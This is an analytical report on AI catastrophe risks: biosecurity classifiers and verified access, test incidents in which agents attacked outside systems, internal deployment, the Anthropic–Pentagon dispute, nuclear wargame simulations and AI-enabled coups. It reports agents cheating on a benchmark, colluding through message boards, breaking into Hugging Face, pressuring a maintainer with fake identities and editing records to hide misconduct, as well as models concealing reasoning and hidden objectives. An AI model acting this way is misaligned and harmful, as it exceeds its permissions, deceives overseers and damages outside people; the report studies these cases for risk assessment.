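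Users complained that the block was far too broad. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, sometimes interrupting a session mid-task, and that the overblocking became a running joke. On August 7 Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People can now use Fable for help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Claude Opus 5, so the change did little for professional researchers.

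Yet Opus 5 is the model that drafted the smallpox-related grant application. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. That is plausible for the hardest tasks, but scientists doing dual-use work can clearly still get competent AI help despite the block.

Other critics doubt that outsiders have enough evidence to judge the risk. *Review of the CB risk determination* critiques Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1 model. It objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no third-party assessment of these risks, although Anthropic had arranged outside reviews of some other risks. It also asks Anthropic to let the model use more computing power in tests, or to justify the amount it allowed. If the tests understate what the model can do, safeguards based on them may be too weak.

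#### The request

Judging individual requests burdens honest users least, and it works best against beginners, who are more likely to ask for something plainly dangerous. Anthropic says it meant its biology classifiers to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which respondents also thought the main danger from AI was that it lowers barriers for less skilled people and states.

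The five cases involved experts, and for the toxin projects the classifiers worked as designed and still allowed most of the research. A separate case involving an Iranian spyware developer was similar. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less reliable when each piece of the work looked harmless by itself. A better classifier would have limited benefit, because the request doesn't contain the missing information about the user.

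#### The person

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, and it has since set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, approved scientists get a Mythos model with safeguards suited to professional research, while everyone else's research questions still go to Opus models. The first participants had enrolled by the time Fable 5.1 came out, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply.

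OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Small laboratories may find it hardest to qualify. A famous university can easily prove that it has a biosafety committee, but a new company or a laboratory in a poor country may have trouble doing so, even if its work is just as safe.

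Verification also relies on people vouching for each other. *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate discount plan in which Anthropic verifies the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but if a biology programme did the same, one careless laboratory head could let in someone Anthropic had never checked.

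The scientists at Biopreparat would have passed a check of their qualifications. A rule based on nationality or institution might have excluded them, but it would also exclude thousands of harmless scientists in the same country, including most of those behind the 35 research efforts. A verification programme therefore still needs to include monitoring of approved users. For this purpose, Anthropic by default requires Mythos 5.2 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

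Anthropic has been less strict about data retention with Fable 5.1. Eligible business customers can use the model with no retention until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data stored on the customer's side. In its threat report, Anthropic describes retention as necessary for identifying misuse, and the platform in the first case hid its content by using a service that kept no data. The lack of retention matters less for Fable than it would for Mythos because Fable still blocks research biology.

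Companies are making these choices largely by themselves. The physician Céline Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind it. (*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the five cases as blocked chats, though the classifiers let much of the work through.) One person interviewed by *Science* had the opposite worry, that a company can now decide a line of research is dangerous and shut it down. Both concerns are fair, and a public body with scientific expertise could address them better than a company's fraud team.

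Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. As much as two-thirds of the lab's support could therefore come from companies whose models it may have to judge, so it will need to show that it can disagree with them.

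## Harm that no one intended: AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents in two safety tests attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Checking users' identities would not have prevented either incident, because the users were the government institute and the AI company running the tests.

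### The UK test

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts. AISI gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the models to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

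In ten of the attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to vetted organisations. The agent researched an open-source project's maintainers, submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

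This went on from July 25 until July 28, when AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour. A human maintainer had already refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. It has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

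| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in 35. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the attempts were independent, but they were not, because some agents picked up what others had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The figures support the view that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour in this test, but they are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

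### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Unlike AISI, OpenAI meant its agents to have no internet access and to work separately. But it had switched off its cyber classifiers and did not apply the other safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble were also not running on these tests.

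The agents got onto the internet anyway and found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

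The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

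The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

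OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
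| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which AI model was behind it (Willison, 2026). It had also contacted the FBI. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before the company whose agents were responsible did.

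Wijk and colleagues' account has limits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, which left out the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and it could redact their report. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

### Capability, tendency and the operators' choices

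With exposure in place of attempts, a rough version of the chain for tests like these is

Expected incidents = runs × P(agent exceeds its task) × P(it succeeds) × P(nobody stops it in time)

Capability mainly affects the third factor. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and a weaker model with the same harmful tendencies would have stayed in its test environment. AISI had allowed earlier generations of models internet access, judging the risk acceptable because those models could do less with it. It admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

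The second factor depends on the model's tendency to act badly when it has the chance. AISI considers this much harder to measure than capability, because testers have to find out what a model will do, not just what it can do. The Hugging Face records are unusually informative about this tendency. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some declined to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the height of the attack quickly joined in.

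OpenAI traced part of this tendency to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards by probing off-limits systems, which made later agents more likely to do the same. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also became more common as training went on.

The operators' choices affected every factor except the model's raw ability. They decided how many agents to run (OpenAI launched tens of thousands), gave them tasks that might have no solution and let some work for days. OpenAI later found in an experiment that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. It also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these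 checks itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the results may be too favourable.

A large run of agents can remain dangerous even if each agent becomes much less likely to attack outside systems. If one agent in 1,000 would attack, a run of 10,000 would include about ten attackers. Making each agent 100 times less likely to attack would still leave about a 10% chance that at least one does, assuming the agents act independently. A single attacker may be enough to cause a problem because it can recruit the other agents.

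#### Recklessness without malice

Testers have a good reason to switch off classifiers. If a classifier makes the model refuse a dangerous task, they cannot learn what a thief with a copy of the model could do. But both organisations switched the classifiers off without watching the agents as they worked, which is much harder to justify.

AISI seems to have misjudged the risk rather than acted recklessly, because it had never seen a model target real people and it stopped everything within an hour of finding out. OpenAI was closer to reckless when it resumed testing on July 7, because its staff had seen agents take over an internal service only days before. However, they had fixed the flaws they knew of, and the people in charge did not understand how much the agents had been cooperating. The difference matters for the forecast because an organisation can correct a mistake once it knows about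 it, but pressure to get results may lead it to take a known risk again.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

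A configuration error explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it kept going if there were signs that the system was real. Anthropic blamed such incidents entirely on the error in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the UK test, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. It did set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

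### Did the agents think it was only a test?

AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its behaviour would be less worrying, and a clearer instruction might fix it.

The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent may keep going even when it knows its target is real. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it judged that it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent's ethical judgement can therefore be a poor predictor of what it does during a difficult task. These were OpenAI's models, though, so the case doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed.

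Testers also face the opposite problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. For example, if a model attacks in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure an attack rate of 3.6%. In real work there is no test to recognise, so the rate could be 10%, nearly three times as high.

Less dramatic cases also occur when a model has broad permissions and unclear limits. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked to create examples of using websites, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system classed the tip as spam. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but not submitting forms. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal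 evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

### What a test incident can show about catastrophe

A fair objection is that none of these incidents came near a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing test scores, not power or destruction. They ran without their usual safeguards, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face case as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents.

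These conditions are not rare, which weakens that last point. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and people will give agents many impossible tasks outside tests too. Companies also want agents that work for days and cooperate. The operators chose to leave the safeguards off, and other operators can do the same.

The agents' harmless goal is little reassurance, because an agent that takes over a hospital's servers to improve its score does the same damage as one that wants to hurt patients, at least until someone stops it. The incidents don't show whether such damage would reach thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike a terrorist, an agent chasing a test score has no reason to seek out the most damaging target, and it may stop once it gets what it needs.

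None of the six known incidents, two in July and Anthropic's four, became a catastrophe, but six cases alone are too few to be very reassuring. Even if one such incident in ten led to a catastrophe, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six did. The true proportion is presumably far lower, because so much else has to go wrong. But if one incident in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, and growing use of agents caused 100 incidents a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 10%. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but weaker evidence that the probability of a catastrophe has risen. The size of the increase depends mostly on how common such incidents become.

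### Internal use is a form of deployment

Restricting who can use a model does little to reduce this kind of risk. The model runs in fewer places, but it still runs on its developer's own research systems, where it may have fewer safeguards and more access than it would in any customer's deployment. Anterola and colleagues' near-zero estimate of the harm from internal use left out such accidents.

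If OpenAI's factor of 100 held generally, 100,000 internal agents without its product safeguards would attempt as many attacks as 10 million customer agents doing the same tasks with those safeguards. The factor comes from one test and probably varies a great deal, but it shows how a model available only inside the company may be more dangerous than one released to customers.

Specialists already treat AI companies' internal use of their own models as a source of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that known or occasional bad tendencies in its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's own use.

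OpenAI has changed its internal practice since July and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

#### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"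 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed only the report, including examples withheld from the public. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had.

A conclusion that depends on models having limited capability gets weaker with each new model. The figures below are invented. They vary what the model could do if it got past the controls, while keeping the model's tendency and the quality of the controls fixed.

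| Model tries to cause serious harm | Controls miss it | Model is able to cause a catastrophe | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 40 |

The company would have to make the product of the first two factors 500 times smaller to keep the probability in the last row at 1 in 20,000. More capable models may also be harder to monitor, in which case the second factor would rise along with the third.

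METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By the time METR published its October review, Anthropic had finished training at least one model newer than those the review covered. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

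#### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources described a dispute over what to do about this. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer the public only products built on them. Others would stop training new models altogether. The sources' views may not be typical of the staff, but both companies have publicly acknowledged that the problem is serious.

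Keeping a model internal is a sensible way to stop criminals and terrorists from using it, provided the company can protect the weights. It did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, in which the main model was already internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases alone would not reduce the risk from internal use, and might increase it if the company kept using the model for its own research during the delay.

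Stopping training would address the cause more directly, but it would mean giving up the model's benefits, and a company that stopped alone might fall behind a less careful one. A middle course is to require evidence of safety before a model is used internally, as for a public release. OpenAI partly did this after July by locking away the research model's weights and keeping its largest planned training run of this type on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

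OpenAI's best argument that it could catch a repeat of the July attack is that the agents wrote down what they were doing. That evidence may become harder to get. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If later models do not accurately write down what they are doing, the same monitoring will miss more of it.

The law may also regulate internal use less than release. The EU's AI Act does not generally apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. The Act might therefore cover a model only once customers can use it, even if the company that made it is already running thousands of copies internally.

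## When the user is a government or the AI company itself

Some of the people who could do the most harm with a model are legitimate users, so vetting would admit them. A government, or the company that trained the model, has access from the start and often faces fewer safeguards than other users. It also has the staff, money and equipment that a terrorist lacks. Most of the later probabilities in the chain are then close to one, so the risk depends mainly on whether the people in charge attempt something catastrophic and whether anyone else can stop them.

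### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

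That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance. For example, an AI system could piece together millions of scattered records that an agency may lawfully hold but that its staff could never connect themselves.

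On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He later cited a power that Congress had created for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems through a supplier.

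### Who should set the limits

The government's main objection was that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This is a serious argument, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Unexpected refusals also happen. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

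However, Anthropic's limits were much weaker than a veto because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The limits would therefore have done little to stop a government determined to break them. They might still have deterred some officials, because a breach of contract gives lawyers, contractors and members of Congress grounds to object.

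One supplier's refusal also achieves little if others will agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If five suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, there would be only about a 3% chance that all five refused.

A law would bind every AI company. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect Americans from surveillance so that they don't have to rely on companies' choices. That seems right, but those in power could break or rewrite the law, so limits set by suppliers are a useful second barrier.

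### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had not given it a chance to respond first, and had no good reason to expect sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

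The Pentagon had separately designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2018 law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

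The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than they seem. Lin gave weight to the fact that Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered. Katsas was concerned with how the company designs its models, and the Pentagon would keep needing new ones.

For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably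 take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The outcome matters mostly because it will influence other developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The outcome probably has little direct effect on the risk of catastrophe, because the Pentagon can get similar models elsewhere.

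### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Simulations are one way to study what such tools might contribute to a war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment at King's College London in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves.

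Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power, loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
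|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear move, including a threat, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

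All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the rules randomly turned some moves into more drastic ones. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of this. At 10%, a game with 20 such moves has an 88% chance of at least one accident, so repeated nuclear threats carry a large risk even if the model never chooses to go further.

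GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won most of its games. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have thought the model was safely restrained.

#### A tendency, not a forecast

These results do not mean that the chance of nuclear war is 95%, because the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more drastic action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders had a high tolerance for risk. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain everything. His argument holds for the differences between the models, but the rules may still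 account for much of the nuclear use by all three.

Payne did not test human players, who might also have used nuclear weapons often, since nobody dies in a game. But he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about all the patterns. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

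### Analysis, advice and authority to act

The chance of war also depends on how often serious crises occur and what role people give to AI in them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crisis which could lead to nuclear war happens in one year out of 20, and that leaders without AI would use nuclear weapons in 1% of such crises. Suppose also that an AI system would favour using them in 80% of crises, roughly as often as the models did in Payne's games.

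| Role of the AI | How it could lead to nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaders decide without it | 1 in 2,000 |
| Analysis | It wrongly reports an attack in 5% of crises, and leaders act on one such report in ten | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Advice | Leaders follow its advice to use nuclear weapons one time in 50 | About 1 in 770 |
| Authority to act | Nobody else has to agree | 1 in 25 |

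Keeping a human in charge greatly reduces the risk here, but only if that person actually makes the decisions. If leaders followed the AI's advice half the time, perhaps because they had only minutes to think, the risk with an advisory AI would rise to about 1 in 50 a year. That is much closer to the risk of giving the AI authority than you would expect from the formal rules.

AI could also make war less likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Better analysis by AI might prevent such false alarms or expose them sooner, but it might also make officers trust the system so much that they wouldn't question a false alarm.

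In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers analysis and advice. But both are political statements that outsiders can't verify, and a country could keep to them while its leaders approved nearly everything an AI recommended.

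### Replacing the people a coup needs

Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. East Germany's secret police alone had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people in the country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, which would remove a long-standing check on power.

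Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 key people, and each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI can replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is 59%. In practice, people watch what others do before they decide, so one refusal may lead to many, and replacing the people most likely to refuse could have a larger effect than in this calculation.

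Davidson and his co-authors worry that heads of state, military officers or leaders of AI companies might openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. They also worry that a few insiders might give a model a secret loyalty, which it hides during tests and later passes on to the models it helps to build, or that a small group might have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons. If AI speeds up AI research, a company's lead could grow quickly, and only a few people inside it might know.

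A coup would not necessarily kill thousands of people, so it might not count as a catastrophe by the threshold used here. But it could easily lead to civil war or mass repression, and a ruler who no longer needs people's cooperation may be very hard to remove.

#### The proposed safeguards

The report recommends that developers train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that they put similar rules into government contracts. It also recommends that developers let independent experts check models for secret loyalties, make their security strong enough to stop their own executives from using a model without safeguards, share information about their models' capabilities, and give several independent groups access to the models. For governments, it recommends buying military AI from more than one supplier and making sure no one person controls enough of it to seize power.

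The Pentagon dispute was an early test of the advice on contracts. Anthropic's two limits covered the use of its models to watch citizens and to replace soldiers. Both uses would help someone carry out a coup, though there is no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon was planning one. The government responded by trying to cut the company off. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a hidden flaw in any one model, but the dispute showed that it also lets officials replace a supplier that refuses certain uses.

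Auditors can check a model for secret loyalties, but how well they can do so depends on their access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, three of four teams found an objective that the researchers had trained a model to hide. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also evaluate Claude by testing its responses to prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, but concern about hidden behaviour is reasonable with any supplier.

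#### Doubts about the argument

The strongest reason to doubt that AI could let a would-be dictator seize power without many human supporters is that it is still a long way from replacing armed people. A model can write code and analyse records, but armies of reliable robots don't exist. Even if AI took over most of the office work, a would-be dictator would still need thousands of armed people to control the streets and guard the parliament.

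Many coups have succeeded with few troops because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, so a shortage of labour may not be what stops most coups. A coup's outcome depends on whether people expect it to succeed and whether they accept the new ruler, and AI might not change these attitudes much. It could help the plotters through propaganda or by faking signs of support, but their opponents would have AI too.

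The plotters would also have to trust their AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked, and an AI this hard to control would be risky to rely on. It might refuse, do something reckless or leave a record that exposes the plan. This protection against plots will weaken if developers make models more obedient, which is one reason it matters whom models obey.

These doubts are good reasons to think an AI-enabled coup is unlikely in the next year or two, especially in an established democracy. They are less convincing as reasons to wait, because governments buy weapons and computer systems that last for decades, and it will be much easier to decide who can command them before they are in use.

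### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Restricting access to a model lowers the risk from criminals and terrorists, but it may raise the risk from those who keep access, because they face fewer rivals and fewer people who can check what they are doing. The table gives invented yearly probabilities of a catastrophe for two cases. In both, restricting access cuts the risk from criminals and terrorists by 95% and triples the risk from those who keep access.

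| Source of risk | Weak actors dangerous: open access | Weak actors dangerous: restricted | Weak actors less dangerous: open access | Weak actors less dangerous: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak actors | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| The few who keep access | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **1.1%** | **0.35%** | **0.2%** | **about 0.3%** |

Restricting access cuts the total risk by about two-thirds in the first case and raises it by half in the second. The starting risks from weak actors are fairly close to Righetti's estimates for an engineered epidemic with and without strong AI help. No comparable estimate exists for how much exclusive access increases the risk of a coup or a war, so the tripling is a guess.

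Supporters of restriction can point out that terrorists and criminals attack people every year, whereas nobody has yet used AI to seize a country. Unlike a lone attacker, governments and companies also have employees who can object, courts they may have to answer to, and a reputation to lose. But AI might weaken those checks, and a government or company that escapes them can do more damage than a lone attacker, and for longer. Restriction also gives someone the power to choose who gets access, as the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

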